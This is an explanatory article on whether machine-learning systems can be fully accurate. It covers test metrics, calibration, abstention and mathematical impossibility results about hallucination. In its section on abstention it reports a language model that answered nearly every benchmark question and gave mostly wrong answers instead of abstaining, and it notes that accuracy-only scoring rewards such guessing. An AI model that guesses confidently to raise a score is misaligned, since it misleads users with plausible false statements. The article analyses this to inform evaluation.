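# Can AI Be Fully Right? The Limits of Accuracy in Machine Learning

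## What accuracy measures and what "fully right" could mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by hand. A system's accuracy is the share of cases in a given set that it gets right. A program that labels 940 of 1,000 X-rays correctly has an accuracy of 94% on those X-rays. People often say that such programs can never be fully accurate, but this can refer to several different claims. One person may be thinking of a mathematical theorem and another of a chatbot that invented a court case, and evidence that settles one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

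On its web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, discusses language models, which learn to predict text and power chatbots. It says that their accuracy "will never reach 100%", because some real-world questions are unanswerable, even for a larger model or one with better search and reasoning. It also says that hallucinations, the plausible false statements that these models present as fact, are not inevitable, because a model can abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

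The statements are compatible because they are about different quantities. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a person whose birth nobody recorded. If the chatbot names a date, it is almost certainly wrong. Replying "I don't know" would not be false, but it would not be a correct answer either, so it would get the same accuracy score as a wrong date. Only the invented date would count as a hallucination.

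*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) limits its claim that hallucinations are inevitable to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training and learned only to imitate a large body of text. Some readers missed this distinction. A German news report on the research, heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, ran under the headline "Hallucinations apparently unavoidable", and a guide from the Illinois Tech Library that lists the paper among its references tells students that hallucinations are inevitable.

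### Four standards

The most demanding reading of "fully right" is a correct response to every possible input. Some programs meet this standard. A program that adds two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million possible inputs, and a programmer can check them all. Nobody can list every question people might ask a chatbot, so no number of passed tests could show that it meets the standard, though a single wrong answer would rule it out. Mathematical proofs apply most directly to this standard because they can show in advance that every system of a given type must fail on some input, though only for the problem as the proof defines it. OpenAI's reason, that some questions are unanswerable, doesn't depend on a theorem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed successor to the earlier paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mention unlisted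 birthdays as questions that will stay unanswerable even if web search and larger models keep raising accuracy. A related obstacle is irreducible error, the error that remains for even the best possible predictor when the inputs do not settle the answer.

Most users would accept a system whose errors are so rare that they do not matter in practice. This leaves open how rare is rare enough and how much harm one error does. At one wrong answer in 10,000, a service that gives a million answers a day would give 100 wrong ones daily. The relevant evidence is empirical and includes test scores, audits of the tests, experiments that vary or repeat the questions, and records of what happened when people put systems to work. A high score alone is not enough. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), researchers at Princeton University call accuracy "necessary but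 insufficient". They had put 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and measured reliability in twelve ways. Roughly, a reliable model is right repeatedly and under small changes, and people can foresee its failures. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports of a gap between test performance and results in use.

A system might also count as fully right if it is never wrong when it answers. This standard allows a system to decline questions, and OpenAI's remark that hallucinations are not inevitable applies to it. Kalai and colleagues show how easily a builder could meet it by combining a database of questions with known answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, with a calculator for well-formed sums, and having the system say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but neither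 does one that says "I don't know" to every question. The standard therefore means little without also measuring coverage, the share of questions a system answers, so the relevant trials are those that count both wrong answers and refusals.

Finally, "fully right" could mean only that a system is at least as right as a competent person, the kind of allowance for error that the mathematician Alan Turing sought for machines in the 1940s. A system that makes many mistakes can meet this standard if people make more, and one that makes very few can fail it if people make even fewer. Testing this requires giving people and machines the same cases and the same information. The result also depends on who counts as competent, since a specialist with an hour to spare is harder to match than a tired generalist. Scores from tests built for machines are a poor substitute for this comparison. Hardt (2025),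 in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, relays the complaint that such scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with humans.

### How a system learns and how testers score it

A program that reads handwritten digits contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine which digit it outputs for a given picture. The developer starts with arbitrary parameters and a large set of pictures, each labeled with the right digit. The program guesses the digits, a formula combines the differences between guesses and labels into a single error figure, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to lower that figure. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. Language models are trained the same way, except that the text supplies its own labels. The program predicts the next word from the beginning of a passage, and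 the passage shows which word came next. Developers follow this stage, called pretraining, with further training that aims, among other things, to reduce false statements.

A good score on the training pictures would prove little, because a program that had merely stored them would get every one right. Developers therefore hold back some cases, the test set, and score the finished program on those. Hardt calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a scoring rule that researchers share to compare systems. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method now rests largely on whether it beats the previous best score on a benchmark. Holding back cases works only if they stay out of the training data. For this reason, the evaluation programme that NIST announced on 27 July 2026 uses data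 that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Scoring also needs a ground truth, the set of answers that the scorer treats as correct, and those answers can be doubtful. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, gives the example of diseases, which medical science splits, merges and redefines as knowledge grows. It argues that where experts dispute the labels, accuracy on a test set is better understood as a check on consistency than as an objective sign of correctness. Other questions have no definite answer without more context. Kalai and colleagues imagine a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that replies about mobile phones. The error cannot be detected from the question and reply alone.

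The test cases must also resemble the cases the system will handle later. In machine learning, a distribution describes how often each kind of input turns up in a given setting. If most of the test pictures show neat digits from bank forms and most of the pictures in use show scrawled postcodes, the distributions differ (a distribution shift), and the test score may be a poor guide. Even without a shift, most people want to know how a system would perform beyond a fixed set of questions. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, the share of correct outputs on the test set, from generalized accuracy, the share a system would get right across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample from that population. In an analysis of 22 language models, NIST notes that two models may differ significantly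 in benchmark accuracy on a set of science questions without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

A system can score 100% on a fixed set of questions. OpenAI says that some models come close on simple tests, and its claim that accuracy will "never" reach 100% applies to harder tests and real use. But a perfect score doesn't show that a system makes no errors. Suppose a system errs on 0.3% of all questions, and a tester draws 1,000 of them at random. The chance that it answers all of them correctly is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 1,000 questions lets the tester rule out only error rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out an error rate of 3 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take a perfect score on about 100,000 questions.

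### A screening test

Accuracy also does not show which cases a system gets wrong. If 100 of the 10,000 people screened for a disease have it, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right about the other 9,900. The rule is 99% accurate but misses everyone who has the disease.

A real test might catch 90% of the ill and correctly clear 95% of the healthy. It would flag 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy people, clearing the other 9,405.

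| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test is right in 90 + 9,405 = 9,495 cases, so its accuracy is 94.95%, about four percentage points below the useless rule's.

Statisticians avoid this problem by reading the table one column or one row at a time. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test detects, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, which is 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, which is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. The rule that labels everyone healthy has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never raises an alarm. A health service that wants to know how many patients it will miss needs the sensitivity, while someone who has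 just received an alarm needs the precision. Here the precision is somewhat reassuring, because more than five in six people who receive an alarm are healthy.

The precision of the same test can change a great deal with the share of people who are ill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill instead of 100, the test would catch 900 of them and raise 450 false alarms among the 9,000 healthy. Two thirds of its alarms would then be true, but its accuracy would hardly change, at 94.5%. The share of people who are ill differs between a hospital ward and a shopping centre, so a precision measured in one does not carry over to the other.

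A forecaster can score high accuracy on rare events while missing many of them, as tornado forecasts from 1884 show. Between March and May, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, counts 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times; he predicted none 2,703 times and was right 2,680 times. His accuracy was therefore 96.6%, and in some districts it was 100% for all three months. A forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley predicted only 28 of the 51 tornado cases, a sensitivity of 55%. The observations used to check his forecasts were also unreliable. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Finley himself acknowledged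 that the 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the territory.

Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in Finley's percentage, which treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult even though tornadoes were very rare. In November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score, which in modern terms is sensitivity minus the share of non-events that drew a false warning. Murphy gives Finley 0.523 on this scale (28/51 minus 72/2,752). A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets zero, as does the rule that labels everyone healthy. The screening test gets 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Peirce's score removes the reward for predicting whatever is common, but it does so by setting a particular trade-off between missed events and false alarms, which may not suit the people affected by the errors. Peirce seems to have seen this problem, since the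 same short paper includes a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks it may be the first analytical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

Accuracy counts every error equally, even when some errors do more harm than others. In the screening example, the rule makes 100 errors, all of them missed patients. The test makes 505, of which 10 are missed patients and 495 are false alarms. If a missed patient does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the total harm is 100*M* for the rule and 10*M* + 495*F* for the test. The test is therefore better when 90*M* exceeds 495*F*, or when a missed patient is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm means a second blood sample and a missed case means death, the ratio is far higher than that, and the test is clearly the right choice despite its lower accuracy. If a false alarm led straight to dangerous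 surgery for a mild disease, it could be better not to screen.

Chatbots raise the same problem, but it is messier because one system answers questions with very different stakes. Kalai and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that an invented expansion of an acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for a lift, and that overestimating the lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. No single percentage can reflect these differences unless somebody first decides how serious each kind of error is.

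### Abstention, coverage and calibration

Unlike a screening test that gives a verdict on everyone, a language model can leave a question unanswered, so there is a third outcome besides right and wrong. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy despite giving far more wrong answers, which illustrates how scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

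Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, was 48% for the newer model and 99% for the older one. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it answered (22 out of 48), and the older one on 24% (24 out of 99). Abstaining thus nearly doubled the chance that a given answer was correct, but it left about half the questions unanswered, and the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it did answer. Neither model was close to "never wrong when it answers". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained is a simplification, because it ignores the size of an error and has no category for replies in which the model hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant.

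To abstain well, a system needs some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual illustration, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days to which she gave a 20% chance, and so on for every figure she uses. She does not need to know in advance which of the 70% days will be dry.

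Calibration is in some ways easier to achieve than accuracy. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can simply say so when it gets a question in that language, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration can also be almost worthless. In the screening example, a program that gave each of the 10,000 people a 1% chance of being ill would be perfectly calibrated but would help no one. The computer scientist Varoquaux explains in a set of lecture slides that calibration constrains the average over a group, not the probability for any one member. Half of the cases rated at 60% might really have a 20% chance and the other half a 100% chance, and the system would still count as calibrated.

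"Calibration" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* reported an earlier suggestion by Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, that any calibrated language model will hallucinate. Here, "calibrated" means that the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text match the statistics of its training data. The suggestion is not an argument against calibrating a chatbot's statements about its own answers, such as "I am 60% sure", which a person can check against its record of right and wrong answers.

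If a system is well calibrated, its user can choose how many answers to give up for a lower error rate. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 99%, then over many questions at most about 1% of its answers will be wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate, but usually the system also answers fewer questions. For the error rate to reach zero, the system would have to answer only when its confidence was 100%, and its calibration would have to hold without exception.

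## Proofs that no program can answer every question correctly

Mathematicians have proved that for some kinds of question, no program can give the right answer every time. The best-known proof is Alan Turing's from 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. It concerns the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Often this is easy to tell. For example, a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops. But a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. Christian Goldbach raised that question in 1742, and more than 250 years later nobody could say whether one does.

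A problem is computable if a single program can correctly answer every case of it in a finite time. Turing showed that the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input, is not computable. If someone had written a checker that always solved this problem correctly, a programmer could use it inside another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker outputs "it stops", and stops if the checker outputs "it runs forever". When Contrary receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about this case and cannot always be right. The argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it applies to neural networks as well as handwritten rules.

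*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes Rice's theorem, which extends the result about whether programs stop to a broad class of program properties. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) gives the example that no program can tell, for every program text, whether that text is a working syntax checker for C++. The same limit applies to a chatbot that reviews code.

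As Valmari explains, every checker fails on infinitely many cases, but for each case there is a checker that answers it correctly. If a checker fails on a case, there is another checker that differs only in storing the right answer to that case. Turing's proof applies to the new checker too, so it must fail on some other case, and the argument repeats without end.

### The diagonal argument

A more general argument uses a method that Georg Cantor published in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A program's text is a finite string of characters, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The argument keeps only the programs that always produce an answer. Questions are also finite strings, so they can be listed the same way. The table shows how such a list might begin, with invented answers to yes-or-no questions.

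| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |
| Answer key | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses each bold answer on the diagonal, and we define this row as the answer key. Program 4 gets the first three questions right but misses the fourth, because the key reverses its answer there. Program 1,000 may match the key on 999 questions, but it misses question 1,000. The list contains every program that always answers, so every such program gets at least one question wrong.

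A small change makes every program wrong infinitely often. Suppose answers can be texts of any length, and the key's answer to question n differs from the answers that programs 1 through n give to it. Program 1,000, for example, is then wrong on question 1,000 and every later one.

The proof constructs the answer key only to disagree with each program, regardless of what the questions mean, so the key need not resemble any set of answers that people want. The halting problem is a more informative example because no program can answer all of its questions correctly either, and programmers care about some of those answers.

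### From programs to language models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) applies the diagonal argument to language models. It treats a language model as any program that turns an input text into an output text and always finishes. Each input has exactly one correct output. The model trains on a stream of correct examples, and its developers can stop after any number of them. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input. This is much broader than the usual sense of a plausible falsehood, since any incorrect output counts, even a refusal.

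All existing language models finish within a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all such models at every stage of their training, and these form the rows of the table. Xu and colleagues therefore get a set of correct answers on which every listed model errs infinitely often. A program can compute these answers, but only by running for longer than any listed model can. For a model outside the list, they make a new list containing only that model and repeat the construction. They conclude that developers cannot eliminate hallucination in the real world, because the formal world of their proof is part of the real one.

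The theorem starts with a model and then constructs a set of correct answers that the model fails to match. If the correct answers are fixed first and are computable, some program gets all of them right, as with the adding program for numbers below 1,000. The theorem rules out only a single training procedure that produces a perfect model whatever the correct answers are. Applying this result to the real world is valid to a point, since people can ask a chatbot about halting programs and other problems it cannot solve. But the result gives no reason why a model must be wrong about capital cities or court cases.

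Xu and colleagues also list tasks that would take existing models too long. One is to write out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, which for length 50 means about 10<sup>15</sup> strings. Another is to decide whether a statement is true in Presburger arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and addition. There is a procedure that always gives the right answer, but its running time grows so fast with the length of the statement that no existing model could follow it in every case.

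Xu and colleagues argue that declining to answer protects a model only until it answers a question outside its training data, because some choice of correct answers would then make it wrong. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to counting every kind of error as hallucination and, like OpenAI, suggests that models can avoid many errors by abstaining.

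*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that a program that always finishes and never answers wrongly must abstain on some questions whose answers are provable. The paper considers a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic, which prove some statements, refute others, and leave the rest open. The program must say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, but may abstain on the open ones. It can search through all possible proofs one by one, and will eventually find a proof or refutation if one exists. On open statements, though, the search never ends, and any rule for giving up will also cut off the search on some statements that do have a proof or refutation. Imamura uses a known result in logic to show that no program that always finishes can meet these requirements.

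### An infinite set of errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the theorem of Xu and colleagues. They construct a single set of correct answers on which every possible language model fails infinitely often. They can do this because they do not require the set to be computable. They also allow a question to have several acceptable answers. For a question that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle, "it can be neither proved nor disproved" would be acceptable.

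Their objection is that the number of inputs on which a model fails does not determine how often it fails. That depends on how often people enter those inputs. Suppose that inputs of length *n* occur with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so that half have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on. A system that answers correctly up to length 20 and fails on everything longer fails on infinitely many inputs. The probability that it fails on a given use is

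2<sup>−21</sup> + 2<sup>−22</sup> + 2<sup>−23</sup> + … = 2<sup>−20</sup> = 1/1,048,576,

or about once in a million uses. Give the same system to people who write longer inputs, a tenth of them above length 20, and it fails one time in ten, although the set of inputs on which it fails is exactly the same. A finite set of errors can also be frequent. If a system is wrong about a single question, and that question makes up 5% of all requests, its users get a wrong answer one time in twenty.

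Suzuki and colleagues then prove that there is a training procedure that, with enough examples, brings the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level above zero. The same procedure works for any set of correct answers and any distribution of inputs. An unlucky draw of training examples could still leave the error rate higher, but more examples make this as improbable as desired.

Their proof uses a crude system that memorizes every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty text for any other question. This works because very long inputs must be rare. However people's inputs are distributed, there is some length that only, say, one in a million exceeds, and there are only finitely many texts up to that length. With enough examples, the system will have seen nearly all the questions people ask. If a question makes up one in a million of all requests, the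 chance that it is absent from ten million examples is (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, or about 0.005%.

The theorem assumes that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as the questions in use, and that their answers are acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call the last condition strong in practice, but say it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable. The amount of data required can also be enormous. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> different strings of exactly 20 characters, and the training data for a program that memorizes answers must include every common one. Even a cleverer procedure cannot avoid requirements of this kind without assumptions about the correct answers. Practical models succeed with less data because language has patterns they can use.

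To calculate in advance how many examples will be enough, developers also need a guaranteed minimum for the share of inputs that are no longer than each given length. Without it, the error rate still approaches zero as data increases, but developers cannot predict how much data they need to reach a given error rate.

The theorem does not cover a mismatch between training and use. Suzuki and colleagues exclude that case to isolate the effect of computability. If trained on last year's questions, their memorizer would return an empty text for every new question this year. The theorem also does not imply that any existing chatbot has a low error rate.

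Even so, the reply achieves its aim. If suitable data and a suitable procedure can make hallucinations as rare as one likes, even for the worst set of correct answers, the diagonal argument cannot explain why they are common in practice. Suzuki and colleagues blame the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires. Their further claim that such rare errors are negligible is weaker. They support it with an analogy to data compression, where engineers routinely ignore improbable messages, but concede that this may depend on the field. One fatal drug dose in a million is unacceptable, for example, even if losing one file in a million may be acceptable.

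### A limit on computation per word

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts from how much calculation a language model does. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it runs a fixed series of calculations on the text so far. This takes about *N*<sup>2</sup> × *d* operations, however hard the question is, where *N* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations in a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

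They argue that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more steps than this. A right answer would be an accident, which they also count as a hallucination. Their examples include listing all strings of a given length and multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows and columns, which takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps by the schoolbook method. In their theorem, any model given a task of complexity *n*<sup>3</sup> or higher in a prompt longer than *n* tokens "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend this to agents (programs in which a language model takes actions), including those that check other agents' work. A checker would have to compare about 10<sup>17</sup> routes to confirm by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest.

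The core of the argument is correct. A model cannot reliably get a task right if the task needs more steps than the model can perform before it must answer. But the theorem is broader than this supports. A complexity of *n*<sup>3</sup> describes the time one method takes, and a faster method may exist, as it does for multiplying matrices. Sikka and Sikka rely on a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems with more time, but that theorem does not show that a particular task needs the extra time. Many ordinary tasks also need far fewer operations than the limit. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, about 1/100,000 of the operations that the small model used for 17 tokens. If a model gets such a calculation wrong, it is probably not because it had too few operations.

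Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed selection only requires adding them up. So the claim that one agent cannot check another's work holds for some tasks, such as proving by brute force that a route is the shortest, but not for others.

Longer written reasoning weakens the argument further, because the limit applies to each token. A model that writes out intermediate steps repeats its calculations for every token and can read its earlier results. At the measured rate of about 6.4 billion operations per input token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 64 trillion operations. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, though they present this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They note that the basic operation stays the same, but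 this is not a strong objection, since an ordinary processor also solves large problems by repeating small steps.

Their remark that models have too few tokens for many complex tasks is more persuasive. They mention the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Apple researchers found that reasoning models' accuracy on this puzzle collapsed as the problem grew. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 1,048,575 for 20. A model with room for 100,000 tokens might write out all the moves for 10 discs, but not for 20.

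A model that can write and run code would not have to print the million moves itself, because a few lines of code can do it. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that composite systems may reduce the limits and that several models working together can do more than one. The news site Futurism, which noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed, quoted a blunter statement about AI agents that Vishal Sikka made to Wired: "There is no way they can be reliable." In the same interview he conceded that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The argument therefore applies to a language model working alone within a limited number of tokens, which is not how developers build most agents.

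A language model that uses a computer as a tool is still a program, so Turing's proof about the halting problem still applies. The main theorem of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, covers only systems that learn the correct answers from training examples. They call the theorem "inapplicable" once a model can also draw on a database or another source of information about those answers.

### How often the hard cases come up

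*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the diagonal argument to describe hallucination as "pervasive rather than exceptional". The argument cannot support that description because it doesn't account for which questions people ask. Work on the halting problem shows that the existence of hard cases reveals little about how common they are.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied a common mathematical model of a computer in which a head moves left or right along a tape with one end. They proved that a fast procedure can correctly decide whether a program halts for almost all programs, meaning that its success rate approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The procedure works for the trivial reason that most randomly chosen programs move the head aimlessly until it falls off the end of the tape. The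 halting problem remains uncomputable in this model, but the cases that make it so are vanishingly rare. Their method does not work if the tape has no end. For that model, they could guarantee success only on about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction that leads to a halt.

Valmari showed that the share of hard cases depends on the programming language. In languages where a program can end with a block of raw data, every checker that abstains when unsure leaves at least a fixed share of programs undecided, counting all programs up to any sufficiently large size. This share is above zero and is the same for every checker. He also described a version of C++ in which a program halts at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Any C++ program can be rewritten in this language, but the share of hard cases shrinks towards zero as size grows, because almost every text is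 a program that halts at once. Neither result measures how hard it is to check the programs that people actually write.

Imamura states that his theorem is about the worst case and does not estimate how often models hallucinate. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise conclude that logical impossibility results like this rule out 100% guarantees. Turing's proof would refute a company's promise that its code checker is right about every possible program. But the proof would not help evaluate a claim that the checker makes one error in 10,000 on customers' code. Someone would have to test the checker on a sample of that code.

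## Proofs about systems that reason like people

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, Alan Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). His proof about the halting problem applies to every program, intelligent or not. The remark goes further and suggests that intelligence and perfect correctness are hard to combine. Two recent papers try to prove something similar. Each defines what it means for a system to reason as well as a person, then proves that no such system can have certain other desirable properties. What the proofs imply for real systems depends heavily on those definitions.

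### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument claims that people can do mathematics that no machine can. It starts from a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed that every consistent and sufficiently expressive system has true statements that it cannot prove. For a system S, one such statement amounts to "S does not prove this statement". If S proved it, the statement would be false. So if S proves only truths, S cannot prove the statement, and the statement is therefore true.

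The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that people can see that such statements are true, and therefore have mathematical insights that machines cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call this argument "quite contested" in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They report the core objection, which is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

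The objection begins with a mathematician whose reasoning follows the rules of some system S. To conclude that S's Gödel statement is true, she must know that S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. She must therefore know that she never makes a mistake herself. Otherwise, she can prove only that the statement is true if S is sound, and a machine can prove that too.

### One problem in many wordings

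Suppose Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm. Someone who can say who is taller can still do so if the question names John first or describes the two as arguing about it. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) use the term consistent reasoning for the ability to answer a problem correctly however it is worded. Bastounis and colleagues argue that any AI with human-level intelligence must try to reason this way because it must pass the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Turing (1950) assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give.

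Their main example is a dosage problem. Two chemotherapy treatments deliver *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> units per second, and a patient needs a total dose of 1 unit in the shortest possible time. The task is to find nonnegative durations *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> that minimise *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> while satisfying *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have 2 seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If both rates are 1/2, any division of 2 seconds between the treatments is equally good.

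The problem becomes hard when the question gives the rates as computer programs. In 1936 Turing defined computable numbers as those whose decimals a machine can write down. In the version that Bastounis and colleagues use, a program describes a number if it takes any whole number *n* and returns a fraction within 2<sup>−*n*</sup> of that number. Many programs describe the same number. For 1, one program always returns 1, while another returns 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. A dosage question can therefore state the rate 1/2 in infinitely many ways.

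In the questions considered here, at least one rate is exactly 1/2 and neither is higher. If the rates differ, a system can request closer and closer approximations until it is clear which is lower. For rates of 1/2 and 511/1,024, approximations within 1/8,192 are enough. But if both rates are 1/2, the approximations never show a difference, and the system cannot tell whether the next one would have. Reading the code of the two programs does not always settle this either, because a program may return 1/2 until some long calculation ends, and nobody has a general method for finding out whether a calculation will end.

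The first part of the paradox is that a narrow system can get every problem right if each problem comes in only one wording. Such a system stores the one wording of the tie together with an answer, such as 2 seconds of the first treatment. For every other question, it compares approximations of the rates until they separate. Given any other wording of the tie, it runs forever without answering, so it never gives a wrong answer.

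The second part is that a system that always answers, and accepts every wording, gives plausible wrong answers infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. As in Turing's proof, the question contains a copy of the system. The two programs that describe the rates run this copy on the question itself, and both return 1/2 until it answers. Suppose it answers after *t* steps. If it recommends about 2 seconds of the second treatment, the program for *a*<sub>2</sub> returns 1/2 − 4<sup>−*t*</sup> from then on, so only the first treatment is right. If it recommends anything else, the program for *a*<sub>1</sub> returns that lower value instead, so only the second treatment is right. The system is therefore wrong whatever it answers. The earlier replies of 1/2 are still valid approximations, because 4<sup>−*t*</sup> is smaller than the error they allowed.

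If *t* is 5, the lower rate is 511/1,024. A system that fails on the disguised question might easily solve the same problem with this fraction written out, which is why Bastounis and colleagues speak of a paradox. They stress that their result differs from the halting problem, where no program can get every case right, because here a program can get every problem right, though only in one wording of each. Consistent reasoning also doesn't always require working out which number a program describes. For example, if a question asks for zero times that number, the answer is zero whatever the number is.

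### Checking, explaining and giving up

According to the third part of the paradox, any separate checker that always gives a verdict on the system's answers is also wrong infinitely often, even if it has a correct solution to each problem. This is because a problem may have several correct solutions. Suppose that the system recommends 2 seconds of the first treatment and the checker has the solution "2 seconds of the second". Both are right if the rates are equal, but the system is wrong if the first rate is slightly lower, so the checker still has to determine whether the rates are equal.

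Even if a checker makes random choices, there is some question on which its chance of a correct verdict is no better than even. If its chance were better than even on every question, another program could work through the checker's possible coin flips, add up the probability of each verdict and adopt the first verdict whose total exceeds one half. That program would always be right without using randomness, which is impossible.

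Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI of this kind cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every question, but a checker could still be right on 99.9% of the questions people ask. A system could also be calibrated, so that the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right about 95% of the time.

The fourth part concerns explanations, by which Bastounis and colleagues mean mathematical proofs. A system can give a correct answer that nobody can prove correct. For example, the programs for the rates could search through all proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics for one that shows some plan to be right for this question. If they found one, they would lower one of the rates slightly to make that plan wrong. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so if the axioms prove only truths, the search never succeeds. Both rates therefore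 stay at exactly 1/2 and any division of 2 seconds is correct, but no proof from the axioms can show that any particular division is correct.

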